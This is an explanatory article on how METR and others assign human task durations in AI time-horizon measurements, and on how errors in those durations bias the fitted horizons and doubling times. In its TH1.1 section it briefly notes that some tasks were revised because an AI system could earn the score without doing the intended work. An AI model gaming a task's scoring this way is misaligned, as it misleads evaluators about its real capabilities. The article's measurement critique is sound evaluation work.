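# Estimated task durations in AI time-horizon measurements, and how accurate such estimates are

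## What a task length is and what an estimate of it claims

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months. Extrapolating that trend, they expected systems that could do a month of human work around 2029.

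The calculation needs a human time for every task in the test. METR paid people to do most of the tasks and timed them. The other tasks have no usable timing, so someone who knows the task estimated how long it should take. If the human times are wrong, the horizon will be wrong even when the AI systems' results are recorded perfectly, so its accuracy depends partly on how well people can estimate how long a task would take someone else.

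### How METR computes a horizon

The March 2025 suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems in machine learning, and SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it by the same method (METR, 2026).

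A baseline is a skilled person's timed attempt at a task under set conditions, and that person is called a baseliner. The baseliners for HCAST were professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. AI agents (language models with software that lets them run commands) then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR reduced every attempt to a success or a failure.

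For each AI system, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links task length to the chance of success:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, t is the task length in human time, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Fitting the model to the task lengths and the record of successes gives the values of h and β that best match that record.

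With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, where the left side is the odds of success. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of one to two on a two-hour task (33%) and odds of one to four on a four-hour task (20%). A β of about 1 is realistic. It puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, at a quarter of h, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

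The formula treats t as exact. The method is adapted from item response theory, which is used in educational testing and usually infers a question's difficulty from people's answers. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time. If the dataset lists a task at four hours but a baseliner would really need two, the curve in the example gives the AI a 20% chance of success when it should be 33%, and a success on that task raises h too much. METR's error bars also omit uncertainty about task lengths. Kwa and colleagues calculated them by randomly resampling task families, tasks and AI runs 10,000 times, without changing the listed lengths. They tested random errors in the lengths only in a separate sensitivity analysis.

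The paper defines t as the geometric mean of the successful baseline times, but 21 of the TH1 tasks had estimated durations instead, which went into the formula with the same weight as measured ones. The estimators drew on quality-assurance runs, in which people tried the task under looser conditions, and on the measured times of similar tasks. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, described a task that he thought had no baseline, only an estimated length. The solver must find two inputs that produce the same code when run through an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses data into a short code.

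The eight-hour length of RE-Bench tasks is a design choice. Baseliners had a fixed eight hours and were told to score as high as they could. METR measured their scores and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours.

Baselines are missing because each attempt at a long task costs a day or more of a professional's pay, and some tasks need specialists who are hard to find. Many attempts also fail, often more than half on the longer tasks, and a failed attempt gives no completion time.

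### Why the geometric mean, and why only successes

When several baseliners succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for n times is the nth root of their product. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task counts as one hour. The ordinary mean is 70 minutes. If the slowest person had taken 480 minutes, the ordinary mean would be 190 minutes and the geometric mean about 95. Rein said METR chose the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others and it did not want them to dominate the figure. Kwa and colleagues add that baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better than the ordinary mean does.

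Leaving out failures is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues accept that it makes task lengths too short, above all for long tasks. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and three give up after six. The recorded length is 3.9 hours, but the median would be more than six if everyone had finished. The researchers excluded failures anyway because many seemed unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Some baseliners lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded people who guessed or quit early and moved on to a task where they expected to earn more. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, could treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes at least six, but Rein thought it would need more attempts per task than METR had.

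Counting only successes also changes what a task length measures. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as other people take to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, so that length reflects something closer to the number of actions a task requires. On that view, a task length is the time taken by someone who already has the skills and succeeds, so an estimator has to estimate that person's time.

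### What "four hours" can mean

When a task author writes "four hours", the number may be the most likely time, the median (half of all people would be faster) or the mean. These usually differ because working times are not symmetrically distributed. A task estimated at four hours can overrun by many hours but can't finish more than four hours early.

Suppose the time people take on a task follows a log-normal distribution with a median of four hours, and about two thirds of them finish in two to eight hours. The most likely time is then 2.5 hours, and the mean is 5.1 hours because a few very slow attempts pull it up. Three people who knew this distribution exactly could give the task's length as 2.5, 4 and 5.1 hours, and all be correct. METR uses the geometric mean, which equals the median for any log-normal distribution. An author who estimates the most likely time will therefore give a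 figure well below METR's.

The choice of worker affects the measured time much more than the factor of two between the most likely time and the mean in the example above. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, who knew the code, on real issues from that repository. A maintainer fixed an error in a plotting script in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Writing simple comments across ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. On the four issues with times for both groups, contractors took 5.5 to 18.6 times as long. These are single attempts, and one contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

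METR's web page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a two-hour task as one that a newcomer with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could complete in two hours. The repository experiment gives some support to that choice, because the AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Other datasets assume different workers. The people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, had to imagine an engineer with "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase", who would know the code better than the contractor but less well than the maintainer.

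A task's length also depends on the skill of the person doing it. Rein's example was a short script to process a table of data, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, while their unfamiliarity with the tasks lengthens them. METR's page says that its durations probably overstate the time an expert needs. Estimates don't necessarily overstate it too, because an estimator may never have pictured an outsider doing the task. Task authors are particularly likely to overlook an outsider's unfamiliarity, since they know where the difficulty lies and have usually seen a solution.

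A task's measured length also depends on when the clock starts. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the sample, they also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had half forgotten, such as how to set up port forwarding. The measured time includes all of this, but an author who estimates a task's length by adding up the steps of the solution leaves it out.

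An estimated duration means the same as a measured time in METR's suites only if it predicts the geometric mean of the times taken by skilled people who are new to the task and finish it, including time spent reading and looking things up. Readers can seldom tell from a bare "four hours" in a dataset whether the estimator meant this.

### Errors as ratios

The simplest way to check an estimate is to divide the measured time by it. If an author estimates that a task takes four hours and the baselines take six, the actual-to-estimate ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too low. In the log-normal example, where the measured time is four hours, the estimator who gave the most likely time would have a ratio of 1.6 and the one who gave the mean would have a ratio of 0.8, solely because they read the question differently.

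Over many tasks, such ratios can show two kinds of error. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, measured by the typical ratio (the median or geometric mean). Scatter is the spread of individual ratios around that typical value. If an estimator's ratio is 1.5 on every task, her estimates have a large bias but no scatter, and multiplying them all by 1.5 would correct them. Ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 show scatter without bias, which multiplying every estimate by the same number would not fix.

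Ratios are better than differences in minutes for comparing durations. A 30-minute overestimate is trivial for a 20-hour task but triples the length of a 15-minute one. The horizon formula also uses log t, so doubling a task's length changes (log h − log t) by the same amount whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. This also means that if every length in a suite were too short by the same factor, h would be too short by that factor.

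Averaging ratios also requires logarithms. If three tasks have ratios of actual to estimated time of 0.5, 1 and 2, the ordinary mean is 1.17, so the estimates appear 17% too low. The ratios of estimated to actual time for the same tasks are 2, 1 and 0.5, which also average 1.17, so the estimates now appear 17% too high. The logarithms of the ratios average to zero in both directions, correctly showing no overall bias.

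The measured time in such a comparison also has errors. Kwa and colleagues count between three and four successful baselines per timed HCAST task on average, and call their task times noisy for that reason. If baseliners differ as much as in the log-normal example, the geometric mean of three baselines will fall below 2.7 hours or above 6 in about a third of cases when the true figure is four. In those cases, even a perfect estimate would give a ratio below about 0.67 or above about 1.5, so part of the scatter in any such comparison comes from the baseliners.

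## How many of METR's task lengths are estimates

METR timed people on most of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, but not on most of the longest ones, and this gap in the measurements has grown. In January 2026, METR reported that only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, while the other 26 had estimates.

METR's results page lists all its task lengths under the heading "Human task duration estimates", including those METR calculated from timed attempts. In the counts below, a length is classed as measured only if METR calculated it from the completion times of successful baseliners.

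### TH1: 21 estimates among 169 tasks

Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 of the 169 tasks they counted in TH1 and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21 (12%), all in HCAST. Within HCAST, 22% of the task lengths are estimates. The 66 SWAA tasks lower the overall share because METR timed people on all of them, and none is longer than 30 seconds.

The 148 also include the RE-Bench tasks. People made timed attempts at these, but METR assigned them a length of eight hours instead of calculating it from the attempts. Kwa and colleagues give the size of the suite as 169 in one place and 170 in others, and the number of RE-Bench tasks as six or seven. The smaller figures are consistent with each other, since 97 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and six RE-Bench tasks make 169, and subtracting the 21 estimates leaves 148. Counting the RE-Bench tasks as unmeasured, 142 tasks have a measured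 length and 27 (16%) do not. Among the tasks of a minute or more, which are those in HCAST and RE-Bench, 26% have no measured length.

SWAA has no estimated task lengths, partly because METR wrote 71 tasks and removed the five that more than one person got wrong. METR employees did the tasks in a web app built for precise timing, which started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. Each task had three or four baselines. In HCAST, METR kept tasks that had no successful baseline and estimated their lengths manually. Removing them would have left only measured lengths, but would probably have excluded many of the hardest tasks.

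Successful baselines were hard to get on long HCAST tasks. People succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts overall, and less often on the longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early. The scheme also paid for at most eight hours per task, so on a task that typically takes 20 hours, only an exceptionally fast baseliner could succeed within the paid time.

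METR also used estimates for some shorter tasks. Its January 2026 comparison of the two suites lists 14 TH1 tasks of eight hours or more, six of which have baselines. At most eight of the 21 estimates can therefore be for tasks that long, so at least 13 are for shorter ones. Estimates account for roughly 8% to 13% of the 156 tasks under eight hours, while 57% of the longer tasks have no baseline.

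### What the estimators had to go on

The people who estimated the 21 durations could draw on quality-assurance (QA) runs and the measured times of similar tasks, so the estimates were more than guesses. Kwa and colleagues also had people complete every task in the suite at least once, including those with only an estimated duration, to confirm that the tasks were possible from the instructions. METR left these attempts out of its baseline figures because its own staff made many of them and others followed a different method.

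An estimate made this way is closer to an adjusted observation than to a guess, but the adjustment is a matter of judgement. Kwa and colleagues don't give a rule for combining a QA time with the times of similar tasks, or say how many QA runs each estimate is based on. Suppose a staff member finishes a task in three hours during QA, and two similar tasks have measured times of five and eight hours. One careful researcher could estimate three hours and another eight, which is about 2.7 times as long.

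QA times may be too short because METR's staff often know more about a task than a newcomer would. Such an advantage can be large. In METR's repository experiment, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. HCAST tasks are self-contained, so a tester's advantage should be much smaller than a maintainer's, but it would still shorten the estimates. But testers may also spend time on things a baseliner would not, such as checking whether the instructions are clear and the scoring works. Overall, QA times could be too short or too long, and the error could differ from task to task.

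A measured time for one task helps in estimating another when the two are closely similar. HCAST groups its tasks into families, one of which consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. A measured time for a three-by-three grid is a good starting point for estimating a five-by-five one. But the 97 tasks fall into 46 families, an average of about two tasks each, so many tasks have at most one other task in their family, and that task may not have a baseline either.

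Selection can also bias these estimates, because the comparison tasks all had a successful baseline and the estimated task had none. If baseliners tried the task and failed, it is probably harder than the tasks it resembles, and an estimate based on their times will be too low. If METR never paid anyone to try it, the missing baseline is much weaker evidence of difficulty. The count of 21 does not distinguish tasks that baseliners failed from tasks that nobody tried.

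METR's results page describes the practice a little differently, with METR using either experts' estimates or the completion times from QA tests where it lacks "reliable human completion times". By that description, a QA time can become the task length without adjustment. Such a length is measured, but it may come from one person's attempt under conditions that METR considered too loose for a baseline. It therefore belongs with the estimates, although it has more evidence behind it than an expert's opinion alone.

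### RE-Bench's assigned eight hours

RE-Bench tasks have no natural finishing point, because people can keep improving their solutions. One task asks for a program that computes running totals on a graphics processor as fast as possible, and another asks the solver to restore as much performance as possible to a partly scrambled language model. METR therefore fixed the time at eight hours and based the pass mark on the scores people reached.

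RE-Bench's eight-hour task length is correct by definition, because the pass mark is the score a typical baseliner earns in that time. The uncertainty is in the pass mark, which comes from a limited number of people. Kwa and colleagues point out that RE-Bench baseliners had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores, whereas METR screened out HCAST attempts that used disallowed AI tools. If the tools helped the RE-Bench baseliners, someone working without them would need more than the assigned eight hours to reach the same mark.

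RE-Bench lengths also differ from HCAST lengths because HCAST lengths leave out the people who failed. If RE-Bench scores are spread evenly around their mean, about half of the people who work for eight hours fall short of the pass mark, so a person has roughly even odds of passing in that time. This matches what Kwa and colleagues call a natural reading of a human time horizon. If METR had timed RE-Bench as it timed HCAST, by recording when each successful person first reached the mark, most of the resulting lengths would probably be below eight hours. METR's regression nevertheless counts an eight-hour RE-Bench task and an eight-hour HCAST task as equally long.

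METR listed six of TH1's 14 long tasks as baselined but did not identify them in its announcement. RE-Bench supplies six or seven of the 14, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. If the six baselined tasks are the RE-Bench tasks, TH1 had no task of eight hours or more whose length came from completion times. If METR counted RE-Bench among the tasks without baselines, almost all the long HCAST tasks in TH1 had baselines. The paper's list of example tasks doesn't settle the question. It includes one HCAST-style task at eight hours, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, but doesn't give the source of the lengths.

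### TH1.1: more long tasks, fewer baselines

In TH1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The number of these with baselines fell from six to five, so the share without one rose from 57% to 84%. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, and they had since passed its quality checks, which evidently did not require a successful baseline for every task.

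METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53 of the remaining 155. It changed the human time for 26 of the updated tasks, so about one retained task in six received a new length within a year. The announcement does not give the size or direction of these changes, or distinguish new baselines from new judgements. The other 27 updated tasks received a new definition but kept their old human time. Any of those times that came from baselines were measured on an earlier version of the task. METR made most of its changes because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI system could earn the score without doing the intended work. A clearer description would probably make a task quicker for people, while closing a loophole could make it slower.

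METR's announcement of TH1.1 does not include the total number of estimated lengths or a separate count for tasks under eight hours, but METR's published figures set limits on the total. The 26 long tasks with estimated lengths are 11% of the 228 tasks, so at least that share of lengths are estimates. TH1 had 142 measured lengths, and METR removed only 15 tasks. If it kept the baselines for the rest, at least 127 lengths in TH1.1 are measured and at most 44% are estimates. This agrees with the statement on METR's results page that the majority of task lengths come from contracted people's completion times.

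METR added long tasks because TH1 had too few of them to measure the strongest systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in TH1 to 2.3 times in TH1.1. The interval narrowed because METR had more long tasks, even though it had measured times for fewer of them. But METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about task lengths, and most of the long tasks in TH1.1 have only estimated lengths. An interval that included errors in the lengths would be wider and would probably have narrowed less.

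### Why the long end counts for more than its share

The share of estimates in the whole suite is a poor guide to how much a given horizon depends on them. Take the logistic curve from METR's method, hold its slope β fixed and ignore the extra weight METR gives to tasks from small families. At the best fit, the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. If METR lengthens one task, the system's predicted chance on that task falls, and h has to rise until the total matches again. For a small change, the effect is:

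change in log h = wᵢ × change in log tᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The sum is over all attempts at all tasks. For attempt i, wᵢ is the attempt's weight, tᵢ is the length of the task, and pᵢ is the system's predicted chance of completing it. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the task is as long as the horizon, and shrinks towards zero for tasks that the system almost always or almost never completes.

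For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, the product is 0.25 on a 12-hour task, 0.071 on a one-hour task and 0.007 on a five-minute task. The same proportional error in length therefore moves the horizon about 3.5 times as much on the 12-hour task as on the one-hour task, and about 36 times as much as on the five-minute task. SWAA's 66 carefully measured lengths have almost no influence on the horizon.

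The durations of long tasks mattered less for earlier systems. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. With the same slope, its product on an eight-hour task is only 0.008, so its horizon would hardly change if that task took four hours or sixteen. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. As the horizons of the best systems pass eight hours, they depend most on the part of the suite with the fewest baselines.

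### How much confidence METR and its critics have in the long tasks

Kwa and colleagues were less confident in their ratings of the longer tasks from the start, because leaving out failed attempts shortens those ratings most. This problem affects measured lengths, and also estimated lengths whenever the estimator used the measured times of similar tasks.

This weakness became more visible in 2026, when METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in TH1, which METR listed at 30 hours. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee attributes the difficulty to the model having solved some of the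 hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to set an upper limit.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A shortage of hard tasks is enough to explain both the notice and the wide interval for Opus 4.6, and it would remain a problem even if METR knew every task's length exactly. Adding long tasks would reduce the uncertainty about where a system fails, which METR's error bars cover. But if METR can't obtain baselines for those tasks, adding them also introduces uncertainty about their lengths, which the error bars leave out.

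In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats every human time as precisely known, even where it used a heuristic estimate because no human had succeeded at the task. The claim that no human had succeeded is wrong for TH1, where someone had completed every task, though not always under baseline conditions. The main objection still holds, because METR's fit treats estimated durations exactly like well-measured ones. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that this treatment affects the doubling time much less than the horizons.

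Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the baseliners an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. If he is right, measured times are a weaker standard than the word "measured" suggests, and more baselines from the same kind of people would not correct the bias. But this is no reason to prefer estimated durations, which could share the bias because METR's researchers based them partly on those baseliners' times.

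### TH2: longer tasks still

METR introduced its next suite, TH2, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix on "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report published the same day as the update, METR added some more open-ended tasks and others "estimated to take humans far longer" than its original ones. The word "estimated" doesn't show whether METR timed people on these tasks, because METR also uses it for measured lengths. But the original suite already included tasks of up to 30 hours, and each baseline on a longer task would take a skilled person most of a working week or more. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks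 of eight hours or more, so it probably has not timed people on most of the new long ones.

Newsroom America gives no count against which to check that inference. Its summary is also unreliable on the earlier suites. It says that humans had completed METR's tasks and that each task was scored by how long human testers took, which leaves out the estimated and assigned lengths. It also gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but Kwa and colleagues found seven.

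Some of METR's new tests have the same problem as RE-Bench. In one, AI systems design new evaluations and METR's researchers score the results. No automatic check shows when a design is finished, so to time a person on this task, METR would have to either fix the working time in advance or decide what score counts as completion. It is not established how many tasks TH2 contains, what share have baselines, who estimated the rest, or how closely their estimates agree with measured times, so the table leaves those entries open.

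| Suite | Tasks | Measured | Estimated or assigned | Longest measured task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1: SWAA | 66 | 66 | None | About 30 seconds |
| TH1: HCAST | 97 | 76 | 21 estimated | Not established; listed lengths reach 30 hours |
| TH1: RE-Bench | 6 or 7 | None | All assigned 8 hours | None |
| TH1.1: all tasks | 228 | More than half | At least 26 | Not established |
| TH1.1: tasks of 8 hours or more | 31 | 5, by METR's count | 26 | Not established |
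| TH2 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

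## Horizon measurements that rest mainly on estimated durations

METR's suites combine measured times with estimated ones. Several other measurements rely mostly or entirely on estimates, because few benchmark builders pay people to do the tasks and time them. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks of AI research and development have no human baseline, or give only the score people reached after 8 or 40 hours. Anyone who wants to calculate a horizon from such a benchmark has to get the human times some other way.

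### Time bands in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and Django. OpenAI published it in 2024, after filtering a larger collection for issues that were clearly specified and whose fixes a program could check. During the filtering, software developers read each issue and estimated how long the fix would take, choosing from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Nobody timed an engineer making the fix.

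The estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and they exclude those hours. For a bug with a 15-minute fix, a newcomer could spend most of their time on that preparation. Kwa and colleagues at one point describe the annotations as "high-context maintainer time", which overstates the assumed engineer's familiarity with the code.

The horizon formula requires a single time for each task, so an analyst has to convert each band into a number. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, the natural choice is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the band's two ends. This gives √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes for the band from 15 minutes to an hour, and two hours for the band from one to four hours. The ordinary midpoints would be 37.5 minutes and 2.5 hours.

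The shortest band has no lower limit and the longest has no upper limit, so the analyst has to choose them. "Under 15 minutes" becomes about four minutes if the quickest fix is assumed to take one minute, and almost nine if it is assumed to take five. "More than four hours" becomes 5.7 hours if the upper limit is set at eight hours, and eight hours if it is set at 16. These choices can change a task's estimated length by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, apart from any error in the developers' judgments.

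Some error remains even in the middle bands, where the longest time is four times the shortest. Even if every developer chose the right band and the true times within it were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, half of the issues would differ from the midpoint by a factor of at least 1.4, which adds scatter but no bias.

Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to check their main trend. Based on developers' time estimates, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own suite with models from 2024. The researchers suspect that the estimates are shorter than the time a contractor would need, especially for the easiest issues. Weak systems solve mainly easy issues, so their horizons would be underestimated and the trend would look too steep. For example, if the horizon appears to rise from 10 minutes to 60 in 180 days, it appears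 to double about every 70 days. If the easy issues really took twice as long as estimated, the horizon rose from 20 minutes to 60 and doubled about every 114 days.

### Lengths from one researcher's experience

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming, computer use and driving. For the main results, METR used published benchmark scores rather than running new experiments with AI systems. It assigned human times to the tasks by whatever method each benchmark allowed.

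METR marked each benchmark by the quality of its human data, using three marks that don't capture all the variation in where the task lengths came from. A tick means that people attempted every task. A yellow square means approximate annotations, as for SWE-bench Verified, or human data on a random sample of the tasks, as for MATH. A cross means estimated durations only, as for LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME.

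| Benchmark | What the AI system does | Source of the task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes issues in open-source code | Developers' time annotations |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers hard science questions | Mean of two experts' time annotations |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | Published traces of human attempts |
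| RLBench | Controls a simulated robot | Length of demonstrations for 18 tasks |
| MATH | Solves contest problems | One researcher's timed attempts at 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Solves harder contest problems | One researcher's estimates, based on the exam's time limit |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming puzzles | One researcher's rule of thumb |
| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | Length of the video |
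| Tesla FSD | Drives a car | Distance, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR counted around 24 tasks with estimated lengths in its own suite, slightly more than the 21 in the original paper. It said it used estimates because it could not get a successful baseline for those tasks.

LiveCodeBench takes most of its problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, two websites for programming practice and contests, and sorts them into easy, medium and hard. Thomas Kwa of METR based his estimates of how long the problems take on his own experience preparing for job interviews, when LeetCode problems typically took him about 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard. He assumed that the times within each class were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from half the typical time to twice that time, so easy problems run from 4 to 16 minutes and hard ones from 20 to 80.

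METR was not particularly confident in this rule, and the AI systems' results are a reason to doubt it. Their success rate falls much more from easy to hard problems than would be expected from a fivefold increase in length, based on METR's main suite. If length alone explained the fall, and had the same effect as in the main suite, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones. METR considers that unlikely and suspects that hard problems are harder in ways that add little time, such as needing an idea that many people never have.

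Kwa timed himself on MATH, a set of contest problems with five levels of difficulty. He built a simple app and worked through problems without a calculator until he had four examples at each level, getting 24 of 28 right. He then treated the times at each level as log-normal and adjusted them for his success rate there.

These lengths are based on real timings, unlike the LiveCodeBench lengths, but the timings come from one person and very few problems. If times within a level vary by about a factor of two in either direction, the geometric mean of four times will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. Timing more problems would reduce that error, but finding out whether Kwa is faster or slower than the baseliners in METR's main suite would require timing more people.

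The duration estimates for Mock AIME required more assumptions. The AIME is an American mathematics exam with 15 questions and a 180-minute limit. Kwa, who had taken it four times, estimated how long a test-taker should spend on each question, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the shortest question gets about 5 minutes and the longest about 24.

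He then adjusted these figures for the chance of success. METR defined the adjusted time as the expected total time spent if people tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. If failed and successful attempts take equally long, this is the time for one attempt divided by the success rate. Kwa imagined a person who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, with a 98% chance on the first question and a 10% chance on the last. The adjusted time for the first question stays at about 5 minutes, but the time for the last rises from 24 minutes to about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam. Most of the range in this benchmark's task lengths therefore comes from the assumed success rates.

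METR made the same kind of adjustment for OSWorld, where people succeeded on 72% of tasks, so a 30-second demonstration counts as 41 seconds. It did not adjust the durations in its own suite, so Mock AIME durations include the time of people who failed, but HCAST durations do not. METR acknowledges that this may make the horizons on its own suite too short relative to the others.

METR found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. It concluded that the trend on its own tasks was probably not an outlier. The study's summary bases this conclusion on GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME and LiveCodeBench, four benchmarks from outside METR's own suite. Kwa estimated the task lengths for three of them from experience or judgement. METR reasoned that the benchmarks are individually noisy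 but show a similar trend in aggregate. This reasoning is sound if their errors are independent, but if Kwa misjudged how long a typical solver takes, three of the four horizons will be off in the same direction. The doubling times are less vulnerable to such an error, because multiplying every length by the same factor leaves them unchanged. They would still be wrong if he misjudged how much longer the hard problems take than the easy ones.

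METR had one check on its task lengths. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half of the AI systems, the odds of failure rose by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of task length. Lengths that were pure guesswork would probably fail this test, as video length did on Video-MME. But lengths that were all a third of their true values would pass, because the test depends only on the tasks' relative lengths.

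### Hours for work that people had already done

One of METR's later measures depends entirely on estimated human effort. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR compared the cost of human and AI improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's records list 82 improvements but not the hours people spent on them. METR therefore interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, estimate the effort behind each improvement.

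Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. METR stressed that the figure is very uncertain. The agreement between the interviews and the model only mildly supports the estimate, since neither method timed the work and the model may have relied on public descriptions that the contributors wrote.

The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Their estimate therefore includes failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its task lengths. If someone spends 12 hours on three ideas that fail and 4 hours on one that works, the improvement takes 16 hours, but a baseliner who began with the right idea might finish in 4.

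### OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) contains the largest published set of figures of this kind for real work, covering the company's coding agents. On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

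These tasks are requests that OpenAI's researchers made during their work. A researcher who gives a task to an agent doesn't also do it by hand, so the task has no baseline unless someone repeats it just to time it. OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes the method. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that reviews the agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI used "the estimated time a human would take to complete the task" as a proxy for difficulty.

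OpenAI did not state in September who or what made that estimate, or which human it referred to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the November bands only as based on estimated human effort, and adds that OpenAI had updated its methodology. A language model probably estimated the hours as well as the outcomes, since people could not easily review so many sessions. OpenAI's September graph omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

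If a model did estimate the hours, the information it was given matters. A model that read the whole record of a session, including the agent's struggles, might judge a task to be long because the agent had found it difficult. Failures would then collect in the longer bands, and success would appear to fall with task length even if it were unrelated to the true human times. An estimate made from the researcher's request alone would avoid this problem, but it would miss difficulties that appear only once the work begins.

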